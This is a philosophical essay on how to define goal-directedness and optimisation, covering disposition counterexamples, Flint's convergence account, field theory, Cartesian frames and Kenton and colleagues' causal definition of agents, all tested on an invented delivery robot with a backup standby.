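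A ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom from a range of positions, called its *basin of attraction*. Nagel excluded the ball by requiring the relevant variables to be independent. The ball doesn't meet this requirement because the laws of motion tie the force on it to its position. A steam engine with a governor, the device that regulates its steam supply, does meet it, because any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms once the governor is disconnected. Tugby leaves readers to choose between excluding the ball and accepting that it is goal-directed to a very low degree.

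An evaluator can use these definitions to test the robot. If the robot drives to the correct door on an ordinary day, it might be delivering a parcel, following a painted line or heading for the light. If she jams the door and the robot passes the parcel through the window, delivery becomes a much better explanation. Persistence also covers internal disturbances, so a system can show it by using spare parts when something inside it fails. Russell cites a finding that wounds heal partly because the underlying tissue contracts and partly because new skin grows over them. If something blocks one process, the other speeds up and the wound still heals in the usual time.

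But a system with no fallback plan may still have a goal and only lack other means of reaching it. Rosenblueth and colleagues count a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although the strike is probably too fast for the snake to correct. Russell describes sparrows that kept rebuilding their nest in the same roof gutter each time someone cleared it away. They were persistent in the everyday sense but never tried anywhere else. He also describes a dung beetle that is helpless without its front legs, because none of its other limbs can do their work.

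### The cat at the mousehole

The first versions of the theory had trouble with failure. A system that never reaches its goal doesn't reach it from several starting positions, so it isn't plastic. Yet systems can consistently fail at something they are plainly trying to do. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots, overcorrects and swings ever wider until it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more as he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, until the water spills.

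We could drop the requirement that the system succeeds, but then we need another way to identify its goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler, whose example Tugby discusses, imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. We assume it is waiting for a mouse, but its behaviour is also consistent with waiting for a bird. We might reply that its goal is a mouse because it would chase one if it appeared, but Scheffler answered that it would also go for a bowl of cream. We don't think the cat is crouching there to get cream, so this test gives it too many goals.

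The cream may be a second means of getting food, or the cat may have separate goals of catching mice and drinking cream. We may be able to tell which from Russell's observation that activity stops when the goal is reached, even if something other than the animal's own effort achieves it. A beetle on its back stops struggling if you give it something to cling to. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells, but not if a transfusion quickly replaces the blood.

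We could therefore give the cat a large meal. If it wants the mouse and the cream only as food, it should lose interest in both. If it ignores the cream but keeps watching the hole, it probably wants something from the mouse besides food. The test isn't conclusive, since a large meal might just make the cat sleepy. It also doesn't show what the crouching is for. A better test would change something that matters to only one of the possible goals. If the cat is crouching to catch the mouse, it should leave when someone fills in the mousehole, but removing the cream from the kitchen should make no difference.

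In the corridor example, the same method can distinguish a fallback plan from a second goal. Suppose the robot finds its door jammed and turns round, and may be heading for either the window or its charging point. If the standby delivers another copy of the parcel and tells the robot, the robot should stop if it was going to the window to get the parcel delivered, and continue if it was going to recharge. This resembles Ward and colleagues' test of guaranteeing an outcome and shares some of its limits. A robot whose goal is to make the delivery itself might still go to the window, as might one that doesn't believe the message.

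### Finks, antidotes and mimickers

Most defenders of the theory would handle failure by appealing to what a system would do in other circumstances. On this *counterfactual* version, the cat is trying to catch a mouse if and only if it would catch one, by persistent means, if one appeared. The cat can therefore be trying even though no mouse ever appears.

In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby shows that this proposal runs into problems familiar from work on *dispositions*, which are properties such as fragility, the tendency to break when struck. The obvious definition of fragility is that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Philosophers have found three kinds of counterexample to such definitions, and each has a parallel for goals.

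A *fink* removes the disposition at the moment of the test. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a machine that cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if anyone tested it. Similarly, the cat might be waiting for a mouse but lose interest when one appears, because its owner offers it salmon at that moment. Tugby notes that critics of goal theories had found cases like this more than a decade before Martin published his. Lowell Nissen described someone who has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock.

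An *antidote* leaves the disposition in place but blocks its usual effect from outside. A large enough pile of uranium has a disposition to start a chain reaction, but boron rods can absorb the radiation and prevent one. In Tugby's example for goals, a bird of prey is still trying to kill even though its prey casts unusual shadows that disorientate the bird whenever it attacks.

A *mimicker* produces the effect without the disposition. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a noise when struck, and someone nearby hates the noise so much that he tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it isn't fragile. For goals, Tugby uses Douglas Ehring's example of a bird that wants to kill its prey but always misses slightly and wounds it, so it behaves as if it wanted to wound.

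The natural reply is to add the condition that nothing interferes, but it is hard to say what counts as interference. In *Teleology*, Tugby discusses a dog that paws at the door of a cave because it wants to get out. If the door opened on to a deep freeze, the dog might decide to stay inside. We could say that the dog would leave if the door opened *and its goal stayed the same*, but that uses the idea of a goal to define a goal. A list of every possible obstacle would never end. If we instead defined an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome, the definition of a goal would mean only that the dog would leave unless something stopped it, which is true of anything.

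### A brick with a reliable standby

Suppose we replace the robot with a brick tied to the parcel. The standby is perfect and acts whenever the parcel fails to move. We can put the recipient on the left or the right, block half the corridor or jam a door, and the parcel still arrives. If we judge only by arrivals, the brick is plastic and persistent with respect to delivery. Even if the standby works only 90% of the time, the brick has a better delivery record than the original robot without a standby, which succeeds 80% of the time.

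The standby is a mimicker because it produces the results we would expect from a persistent system, just as the man who hates styrofoam produces the result we would expect from a fragile dish. Tugby's definition of persistence correctly excludes the brick because it requires *the system* to make the compensating changes. An evaluator who looks only at the delivery record does not check whether this requirement is met.

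The definition should require that the system's own response to the disturbance produces the compensation, not only that the changes take place in the system. Suppose a door jams and the standby operator turns the robot's wheels by remote control. The robot's movements compensate for the obstacle, but the operator has worked out what to do. This requirement is close to the idea behind Frankfurt's coasting driver, who guides the car because he is himself ready to correct it.

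The answer still depends on what counts as the system. The brick and the standby together respond to obstacles, so the pair is goal-directed, but the brick alone isn't.

A standby can also hide a robot's persistence. If the standby takes the parcel the moment a door jams, the robot can't use its fallback plan of passing the parcel through the window. The standby is then an antidote for the robot, and would be a mimicker for the brick. To tell the robot from the brick, an evaluator could disconnect the standby or delay it long enough for the robot to try something else.

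### Three attempts at a repair

Lewis tried to repair the definition of dispositions by holding fixed the intrinsic property that underlies the disposition. A live wire has some internal condition that makes it live. Lewis asks what would happen if something touched the wire and the wire kept that condition for long enough. It would then conduct, so Martin's machine is no longer a counterexample.

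The clause also handles finks in the corridor. Suppose a safety system cuts the robot's power by radio at the first bump, so the robot never reaches the recipient. If we hold its power supply and software fixed, it drives on and delivers the parcel. But the clause doesn't help if someone bars the window whenever the door jams, because the robot then fails even though all its internal properties stay the same.

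Lewis also required the underlying property to help cause the response. A brick's inability to move is one of its properties, and it helps cause the delivery by prompting the standby to act. If the response is "the parcel arrives", the brick therefore seems to pass. It fails only if we specify that the brick has to deliver the parcel itself. So even when we hold the inside of a system fixed, we still have to say whose response we are testing.

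David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed instead that something has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A glass can therefore be fragile even if it would survive a blow in a few situations. We can apply this to goals by giving three objects the same invented list of tests. Two of them are robots that always read the recipient's position correctly. The flexible robot can drive round obstacles and use the window, while the rigid robot stops at any obstacle.

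| Test | Flexible robot | Rigid robot | Brick |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient changes rooms | delivers | delivers | fails |
| A box blocks half the corridor | delivers | fails | fails |
| The door jams | delivers | fails | fails |
| The door jams and someone bars the window | fails | fails | fails |
| A radio signal cuts the power after a bump | fails | fails | fails |
| Deliveries without a standby | 60% | 20% | 0% |
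| Arrivals with a standby, r = 0.9 | 96% | 92% | 90% |

Without a standby, the proportions give a sensible ranking. A fink or an antidote now makes the flexible robot fail one test, but that failure no longer means it lacks the goal. If we add Lewis's clause and hold the power supply fixed, the flexible robot passes four tests out of five and the rigid robot passes two. But when we count arrivals with the standby connected, the three scores are close together, and with a perfect standby they are all 100%. Proportions therefore don't solve the problem of mimickers unless we count only what the system does itself.

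The scores also depend on which tests we choose. If we added ten more ways to bar the window, the flexible robot would pass only 3 of 15 tests, or 20%, which is what the rigid robot scored before. If we instead added ten boxes of different sizes, it would pass 13 of 15. We need a reason for choosing the tests other than that the flexible robot does well on them. According to Tugby, critics have also worried that this account is trivial. Unless "suitable" has a meaning of its own, the definition means only that a system has a goal if it succeeds as often as systems with that goal do.

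Still, the proportional version seems the most useful of the counterfactual definitions. An evaluator has to choose a range of obstacles under any of them, and she can publish her list so that others can criticise it. The proportional version also fits the idea that goal-directedness comes in degrees. But a low score may reflect a lack of skill. The rigid robot might be as strongly directed at delivering the parcel as the flexible one, but lack the skill to use a window.

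### Do goals explain the counterfactuals?

Tugby doubts that counterfactuals can define goals at all. His dilemma is that either a dog has the goal of leaving because it would go through the door if the door opened, or it would go through the door because it has that goal. The second answer is more natural, but someone who accepts it can't use the counterfactual to explain what the goal is.

His own view is that goal-directedness is a *power*, a real property directed towards a result whether or not that result comes about. Such powers belong to complex systems and are plastic and persistent. They make the counterfactuals true, but sometimes an antidote or a fink makes the usual counterfactual false, which doesn't show that the power was never there. The flexible robot would therefore have the power to deliver even on a day when every route is blocked, and the brick would lack it even with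 a perfect standby.

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a power to be directed at something. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist, while others consider it a relation between properties or a basic fact that we can't explain further. Tugby admits that it isn't clear how a power can be directed at an impossible goal, such as discovering an element that doesn't exist. He also notes that if goal-directedness requires only a little plasticity and persistence, almost every power might count as goal-directed.

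Someone who wants to avoid irreducible goals can answer the dilemma fairly well for a computer-controlled robot. The robot would go to the window because of its program, its sensors and the layout of the corridor, and an engineer can describe all of these without mentioning goals. We therefore don't need an irreducible power to explain why the robot would do what it would do. Scheffler's problem remains, however, because we still have to explain which of the many things the robot would do reveal its goal.

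Realism about powers also gives an evaluator little practical help. If a robot fails in unusual conditions, realism is a reason not to conclude that it lacks a goal. But to find out whether the robot has the power, she still has to vary the conditions or examine its internals.

Some theorists also require an internal representation of the goal. Fred Adams thought that a thermostat's dial setting could represent its target temperature, even if the room never reached it. Tugby objects that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything to itself. This objection is weaker for a robot that stores a map showing the recipient's position, and Tugby allows that sufficiently complex computers might have representations.

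### Does the direction come from outside?

The theories so far place the goal in the system itself. Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock have proposed that the direction comes instead from a larger *field* that surrounds the system. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) gives the example of a sea turtle that follows the earth's magnetic field back to the beach where it hatched. The turtle shows plasticity because the field is there wherever it starts, and persistence because the field is still there after a current has carried it off course.

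They also describe experiments with dung beetles, which roll their balls away from the dung pile in a straight line so that other beetles won't steal them. When researchers put shields on the beetles' heads to hide the night sky, the beetles became disorientated. Beetles that could see the Milky Way kept going straight. A theory that covered only the beetle's brain and muscles would leave out the sky it was using for guidance.

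The theory applies easily to machines. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) say that the sound of a ship guides a homing torpedo and signals from cell towers direct a self-driving car. The conference abstract *Field goals* (2022) gives the example of a car that follows satellite signals to a waypoint. We can create a similar field by putting a radio beacon on the recipient in the corridor. The robot can then find the recipient from anywhere and return to its course if something pushes it aside.

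A system's inner workings still matter in this account. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) acknowledges that a beetle couldn't move away from the pile without its visual system, motor controls and neural pathways. Babcock and McShea therefore treat a field as necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness. For example, the beacon doesn't direct a brick, even when the brick is within its range.

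However, they also claim that only the field directs, which seems too strong. Suppose two robots receive the same signal from the beacon, but one drives towards the recipient and the other drives away. They are in the same field but have opposite goals, so the difference must come from inside the robots. The signal indicates where the recipient is, but it doesn't determine how each robot uses that information.

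A robot that works from a stored map is also a difficulty for the theory, because it can steer round a box and return to its route without any signal from the recipient. Babcock and McShea could reply that a field need only be outside the part it guides. In their view, a hormonal field inside an animal can guide a group of its cells, and wants and intentions can guide behaviour in a similar way. If the map counts as guiding the wheels, the theory covers the robot, but the direction then comes from inside the robot, and the theory disagrees much less with the older ones.

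Critics have also complained that theories like this one count too many things as goal-directed. Babcock and McShea accept that a ball in a bowl is minimally goal-directed, and even treat the sloping bank of a lake as a field that directs rain into the lake. They reply that their notion of a field is no more permissive than other philosophers' notion of a mechanism. But a perfect standby returns a stray parcel to its recipient much as the bank directs rain into the lake, so the theory may imply that the *parcel* is slightly goal-directed, which is of little use to someone who wants to know about the robot. The John Templeton Foundation's *Purpose, Agency and Field Theory*, a grant description for further work, acknowledges that the theory's supporters still need to explain what counts as a directing field and how fields direct things.

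Other recent work still looks for goals within the organism. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama start from how a living thing maintains its own organisation. They describe goals as temporary patterns towards which its sensing and movement tend. A network of means and ends links these patterns to its self-maintenance. A delivery robot doesn't maintain itself as an animal does, so it is unclear whether it could have goals in this sense. For Scheffler's cat, though, the network offers a way to connect the mouse and the cream. If both help keep the cat alive, they can be separate goals of its current behaviour and also alternative means of meeting its needs.

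## Can optimisation be defined by convergence on a target?

The removal test compares the world with and without one object, such as a robot. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead treats the object and its surroundings as one physically closed system, containing both whatever does the optimising and whatever it works on. A *configuration* is one complete arrangement of the system's parts. The system is an *optimising system* if it tends to move from anywhere in a large set of configurations, its *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller *target configuration set*, and still does so if disturbed on the way.

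This is close to persistence, except that Flint doesn't require any particular part of the system to make the compensating changes. This difference matters a good deal when there is a standby.

### A square root and a ball

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with the guess x = 1 and measures its error as (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. At each step it calculates the slope of the error, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x downhill by a thousandth of that slope. The slope at 1 is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. If someone pauses the program and overwrites the guess with 3, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses still converge on 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable they were using.

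The basin of attraction is smaller than Flint says. He includes every number the computer can store, but from −1 the program converges to −√2 instead of √2, and from 100 each step overshoots by more than the last. The definition still holds, because he expects every basin to have a boundary.

His other main example is a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. He counts this as a weak optimising system. Then he adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop an unaided ball, but the robot can lift the ball over it. The valley, ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance, so they form a stronger optimising system.

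The robot in the valley is in effect a backup for gravity. On a day without barriers, the ball reaches the bottom anyway, so the robot scores zero on the removal test. On Flint's account, the robot's readiness to act makes the whole system more robust even on that day.

He describes optimising systems in three ways:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone scrambles critical parts of its memory.
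- *Duality* is how clearly the system divides into an engine that does the optimising and an object that it optimises. A robot moving a vase divides clearly. A tree doesn't, and it can grow a whole new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base.
- *Redirectability*, which Flint calls retargetability, is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory registers could make the robot take the vase elsewhere. No such change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

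### The lid, the liver and the Go player

Flint's definition excludes Filan's bottle lid as an optimiser. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to come back. Unlike Yudkowsky, Flint doesn't need to ask whether the lid has a simpler description.

But the requirement that the target be smaller than the basin may exclude too much. One reader of the essay imagined a highly capable AI that wants only to keep a chess set in a certain position, and stops caring once anyone disturbs it. The AI might work hard to guard the board, yet its basin and its target seem to be the same. Flint could answer that the real target is a board with no intruders near it, which is smaller than the basin. That seems a fair answer, though it makes whether the AI counts as an optimiser depend on how we describe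 the target.

Flint agrees that a person earning money, together with the economy, is an optimising system, but he denies that we can sensibly ask whether the person's liver is the part doing the optimising. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. We can say that the system needs the liver, but he doesn't expect to find an exact set of parts that does the optimising.

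This concession is larger than necessary. Filan asked whether his liver optimises his income, and we can answer "no" using Flint's definition if we draw a smaller boundary around the system. The liver and the blood passing through it tend to return to a low level of alcohol after a drink, so together they converge on a target, but they don't respond if someone empties his bank account.

The Go player is a harder case. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan thinks he would count as optimising to win under Flint's definition, though maybe only against a weaker opponent. The opponent matters because a closed system has to include both players, so whether it converges on a win for Filan depends on who is stronger. The game tends to end in a win for him from many different positions if his opponent is weaker, but in his defeat if his opponent is stronger, even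 though he chooses his moves in the same way and may be trying just as hard.

Shin, the master behind Filan, makes the problem worse. Suppose the opponent is better than Filan but worse than Shin. As long as Filan plays respectable losing moves, Shin doesn't intervene and the side loses. If Filan vanishes, Shin takes over and the side probably wins. Against an opponent weaker than Filan, the side tends to win whether or not Filan is there, so we can say that the room is optimising for a win. But Filan wanted to say that he himself is optimising for a win, and for that he needs a way to get from a claim about the room to a claim about the player.

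### The corridor, twice

The same gap appears in the corridor example. Suppose the system includes the corridor, the parcel, the recipient, the robot and a perfect standby, and the target is every configuration in which the recipient has the parcel. The parcel reaches the recipient from any starting position and through either door, so this is an optimising system by Flint's definition.

The corridor is still an optimising system if someone removes the robot. A critical review of *The ground of optimization* points out that the phrase "despite perturbations" adds nothing to the definition, because a perturbation only moves the system to another configuration, and all that matters is whether that configuration is also in the basin. Removing the robot is one such perturbation, and with a perfect standby, the corridor without the robot is still in the basin.

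If the evaluator keeps the standby idle for the whole run, the robot delivers 80% of the parcels by itself, and none arrive without it. Flint gives no threshold for how strong a tendency has to be, but 80% is well above the 50% a robot would deliver by picking doors at random.

The robot could succeed 80% of the time and still be unable to recover from a disturbance. Suppose someone turns it to face the other door just after it has chosen one. A robot that looks for the recipient again still succeeds 80% of the time, but one that looks only once goes through the door it now faces, so it succeeds only when its original choice was wrong. The figures below are calculated for this invented example.

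| What happens to the robot | Perfect standby | Standby with r = 0.9 | Standby held idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Someone turns it round, and it looks again | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Someone turns it round, and it doesn't look again | 100% | 92% | 20% |
| Someone removes it | 100% | 90% | 0% |

The columns describe different systems. Flint's perturbations are single changes, after which the system evolves by itself. If the evaluator distracted the standby for only a minute, it would rescue the parcel a minute later. She has to keep the standby idle throughout, much as Halpern's definition of causation holds a backup at its actual value. Flint's definition doesn't require this, since he wants to study the whole system and doesn't expect to be able to assign credit to its parts.

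### Looking for the engine

One of Flint's two clues for finding the part that does the optimising is duality. A system with a clear engine may cope well with disturbances to the object but break down when someone disturbs the engine. This clue works for the corridor while the standby is idle, because the robot can handle a parcel that starts in an unusual place, but cutting the robot's wires ends deliveries.

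With a perfect standby, no parcels go missing when someone cuts the wires, so the robot no longer looks like an engine. Looking for the part whose failure stops the convergence is the removal test applied to components, and backups defeat it in the same way. Internal redundancy causes the same problem. A well-built AI system should keep working when one of its servers fails, but this doesn't mean the server was doing nothing before.

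The other clue is redirectability: if changing a few bits in one place gives the whole system a new target, that place may be where the system stores its goal. Suppose a second person is waiting behind the other door, and an engineer swaps the name in the robot's memory. With the standby idle, the share of parcels reaching the original recipient falls from 80% to 20%, and the second person gets the rest. But a perfect standby that still has the old name gets every parcel to the original recipient. If the engineer instead changes only the name in the standby's memory, every parcel ends up with the second person. By this test the pair's goal is in the standby, although the robot usually chooses the original recipient's door.

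That is a reasonable conclusion about the pair, since the standby acts last. To learn about the robot's goal, the engineer again has to keep the standby idle.

Kenton and colleagues call Flint's proposal insightful but note that he leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. They doubt that redirectability would settle this in a causal model, because intervening on almost any variable changes the probabilities of the outcomes. For example, jamming a door changes where parcels end up, even though the door makes no decisions.

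Flint's version is more demanding than this suggests, because the changed system must converge on its new target as robustly as it did on the old one. A jammed door usually fails this test because the parcels are simply lost. Still, some changes outside the robot would pass. If the robot follows a radio beacon on the recipient, moving the beacon to the second person redirects deliveries as well as editing the robot's memory would. A reader of Flint's essay made a similar point about thermostats. We can make a room warmer by turning up the dial or by making the thermometer read too low, but it is harder to do so by altering parts that come after the decision, such as the radiator. Redirectability therefore narrows the search for an agent's goal to things that feed into its decisions, but it doesn't separate the goal from the information the agent relies on.

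Work in robotics suggests another way to separate a robot's contribution from that of its surroundings. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) examines how much of a running machine's robustness comes from its natural dynamics, such as springy legs, before anyone designs a controller or chooses an objective for it. It looks at combinations of states and actions and identifies robust sets that hold for every robust controller. We can apply this idea to the corridor. Any choice of door is safe with a perfect standby, but only one is safe when the standby is idle, and a high delivery rate then becomes evidence about how the robot chooses.

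### Which configurations count?

Flint's definition also depends on how we count configurations. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* objects that it makes little sense to call the target smaller than the basin when both are infinite. For example, a square-root program may end up anywhere in a short interval around the right answer. That interval contains as many numbers as the whole positive line, although the program has clearly narrowed the range of possible answers. We could compare lengths or probabilities instead, but then we have to justify that choice, as we did with the baseline for Yudkowsky's bits.

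Another reader of Flint's essay showed that adding irrelevant detail can make a basin arbitrarily large. Suppose the robot has a thousand indicator lights and switches them all off when it starts. If we include the lights in the configuration, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many starting points but the same number of end points. The robot then looks like an extremely powerful optimiser, even if it never delivers a parcel. The reader suggested using the simplest adequate description, but doubted that all observers would agree on which one that is.

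Time raises a similar problem, because every machine eventually wears out and so nothing stays at its target for ever. Flint suggests either assuming an external power supply or asking only whether the system reaches its target by some time T. When there is a standby, the answer can depend on the choice of T. In the example of the two nurses, if T is a quarter past ten, the patient gets the medicine in time only if the first nurse acts, but if T is eleven, either nurse is enough.

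The review of Flint's essay also objects to a sharp division between target states and all others, and favours a utility function, which can rank outcomes by degree. For example, if the target is just "the recipient has the parcel", a prompt delivery by the robot and a late one by the standby count the same. A utility function that penalises delay would distinguish them, so the robot would make a difference even if the standby never failed.

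The later paper *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes these choices explicit by giving concepts from Flint's essay technical definitions in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change according to fixed rules. A configuration is the state of every cell in the grid, and one can separate a pattern from its environment by marking it out at the start.

Even in Conway's Game of Life, simple patterns can look like optimisers. Four live cells in a square stay as they are. If one is killed, the other three each have two live neighbours and survive, while the dead cell has three and comes back to life. This restores the square, although adding live cells next to it can destroy it. The empty grid also recovers from small disturbances, because a few isolated live cells soon die. According to a discussion of the work, if this makes the empty grid an optimising system,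 every finite pattern counts as one too, since it can also absorb stray cells that die out. A precise definition of configurations therefore isn't enough to exclude trivial cases.

### Cartesian frames

Flint was reacting to a problem that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Real agents are made of ordinary parts that other things can modify, but traditional theories of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separate from its environment. Flint stopped assuming a division between the two, while Garrabrant made the division an explicit choice that we can change.

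Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set A of things the agent can do, a set E of states the environment can be in, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair:

A × E → W

We can write a frame as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each state of the environment. To keep the table small, suppose the robot can carry out any option without error, and the standby either works perfectly or is out of order.

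| The robot's option | Standby works | Standby is out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the recipient's door | parcel arrives | parcel arrives |
| Go to the other door | parcel arrives | parcel missing |
| Stay in the cupboard | parcel arrives | parcel missing |

According to Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent can *ensure* a result if some row contains only that result, and can *prevent* it if some row doesn't contain it. The agent *controls* the result if it can do both. The robot can ensure delivery by going to the recipient's door, but it doesn't control delivery because it can't prevent it: the parcel arrives in every row when the standby works.

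Garrabrant's example has the same structure. A person can choose whether to carry an umbrella, but in one possible environment a meteor hits the earth before she is born. Because of that environment, none of her choices ensures anything about umbrellas, so she controls nothing. Garrabrant therefore introduces the operation *Assume*, which deletes columns. If we assume there is no meteor, she controls whether she has an umbrella. If we delete the column in which the standby works, the robot can both ensure and prevent delivery, so it controls delivery.

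*Assume* gives a precise meaning to "hold the standby idle". Two further operations move the boundary between agent and environment. *Internalize* transfers a choice from the environment to the agent, so we can treat the robot and standby as a single team, as the warehouse manager does. *Externalize* transfers it back, so the robot is the agent again and the standby is part of its environment. The team controls delivery without any assumption, because it can prevent delivery by sending the robot to the wrong door and leaving the standby switched off.

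Frames also show what we lose by describing outcomes too coarsely. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows with identical entries as the same act. In the table, going to the wrong door and staying in the cupboard are the same act. If the standby always works, going to the right door is also the same act, so the robot has only one option as far as delivery is concerned. Going to the right door becomes a separate option again if the entries also record who delivered the parcel.

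However, a frame describes only what an agent could do. Garrabrant deliberately leaves out what it does, what it wants, and how likely the environment's states are. One proposal for combining frames with Flint's definition is to count something as an optimiser if it has chosen an option that leads to a target set in a large range of environments. This is promising, but the result depends on which environments the range includes. Every option passes, including staying in the cupboard, if the standby works in all of them, but only going to the recipient's door passes if the range also includes environments where the standby is out of order.

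There is not always one correct frame. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that important quantities, such as which policy is best, can change with the boundary. On this view, whether something is an agent depends on such choices. Even if the boundary is a choice, not every answer is correct. Once an engineer has specified that she is asking about the robot with the standby held idle, the robot's delivery rate is a fact that someone else can check.

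### Boundary, perturbations and what stays fixed

If a system has fallback routes, the claim that it "converges on delivery" is incomplete. A definition based on convergence has to specify the system's boundary, the perturbations, and what stays fixed.

The boundary determines which system's convergence we are measuring. If the standby is inside, its rescues count towards the system's success. If it is outside, we still have to specify what it does during the test, because it can deliver parcels just as well from there.

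Different perturbations test different abilities. Moving the recipient tests whether the robot chooses its door according to where she is. Turning the robot round tests whether it corrects itself, and removing the robot tests whether the rest of the system can manage without it. An evaluator who reports only that the system is "robust" could mean any of these.

The conditions an evaluator holds fixed determine which routes to the target are open. Keeping the standby idle blocks the route that doesn't depend on the robot. Barring the window would block one of the robot's own fallback plans. That might be useful for studying how the robot uses doors, but it would understate how persistently the robot pursues delivery. An evaluator interested in the robot's goals should therefore usually disable the standby and leave the window open.

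Even with these details filled in, a high delivery rate doesn't establish that the robot chooses a door *because* the parcel will arrive. If the floor sloped, parcels could roll into the recipient's room while the standby stayed idle, and they could recover from a push as well as the robot does. If the recipient moved, the parcels would keep rolling into the empty room. The review of Flint's essay makes a related complaint, that convergence leaves out learning. The reviewer holds that an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which world it is in. If this ability isn't required, bacteria spreading an infection count as optimisers just as a planning machine does, though protecting people from the bacteria takes very different measures from protecting them from the machine.

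## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that reasons move an agent to act. A firm chooses the price it expects to bring in the most profit, so it would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A sloping floor isn't an agent by this definition, because it doesn't respond to where its parcels end up.

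Unlike the removal test, which checks whether the outcome depends on the system, this definition requires the system's behaviour to depend on how the outcome comes about. It therefore easily handles the case of Filan's liver. If his employer began paying people more for being ill, his liver would clear alcohol just as before, so its effect on his bank balance is incidental.

### The mouse on the ice

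Kenton and colleagues' main example has three squares in a row. A mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, so that q = 0.1. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should choose left. It should also choose left if q stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25, because it will then usually end up on the side it didn't choose. If both changes happen, they cancel out and right is the better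 choice again.

This model has two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* describe what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies the rule that determines it. The mechanism variables here are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and the usual location of the cheese.

If the experimenter picks up the mouse during one trial and puts it on the left, she changes an object-level variable after the mouse has settled on a policy. If she spreads grit on the ice for every trial, she changes a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt its policy.

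Researchers who use causal models often assume that mechanisms are independent of each other. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in every country, however mountainous it is. An agent violates this assumption because its policy depends on how its actions affect outcomes.

### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition into a procedure for finding agents. To learn whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter fixes all the remaining variables, changes the first and observes the second. She repeats this for every setting of the remaining variables, and draws an arrow from the first variable to the second if the second responds in at least one setting. For the mouse, she will find arrows to the policy from both the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese.

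She must then distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. To do this, she can hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing. A mouse that cares about its position only as a way to get cheese will then stop adapting to the ice. She also checks what happens when the mouse's choice has no effects, for instance by putting it on a random square whatever it chooses. A policy that adapts for the sake of its effects should then stop responding to anything.

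An arrow is *terminal* if it remains when she cuts off the later effects of the variable it comes from, but disappears when she cuts off the effects of the choice. If an arrow is terminal, the procedure labels the variable it comes from a utility and the choice whose policy it points to a decision. Here the utility is getting the cheese, and the decision is whether to go left or right.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this produces the correct diagram under five assumptions. Three are especially relevant to fallback routes:

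- After any change of mechanism, every agent adopts the best policy available to it.
- An agent that is indifferent between policies follows a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule she likes.

Few real experiments meet these conditions, and there are a great many tests to run. In an online discussion of the paper, Zachary Kenton estimated that the amount of work grows with the square of the number of variables. This is about right for the number of pairs, but each pair needs testing at many settings of the other variables. With ten yes-or-no variables, the other eight have 256 combined settings. His co-author Tom Everitt replied that the research is mainly of conceptual value and that having a practical algorithm hardly matters. That seems fair, since an evaluator can use the definition to choose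 a few informative tests without running them all.

### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

The rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent either, because if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

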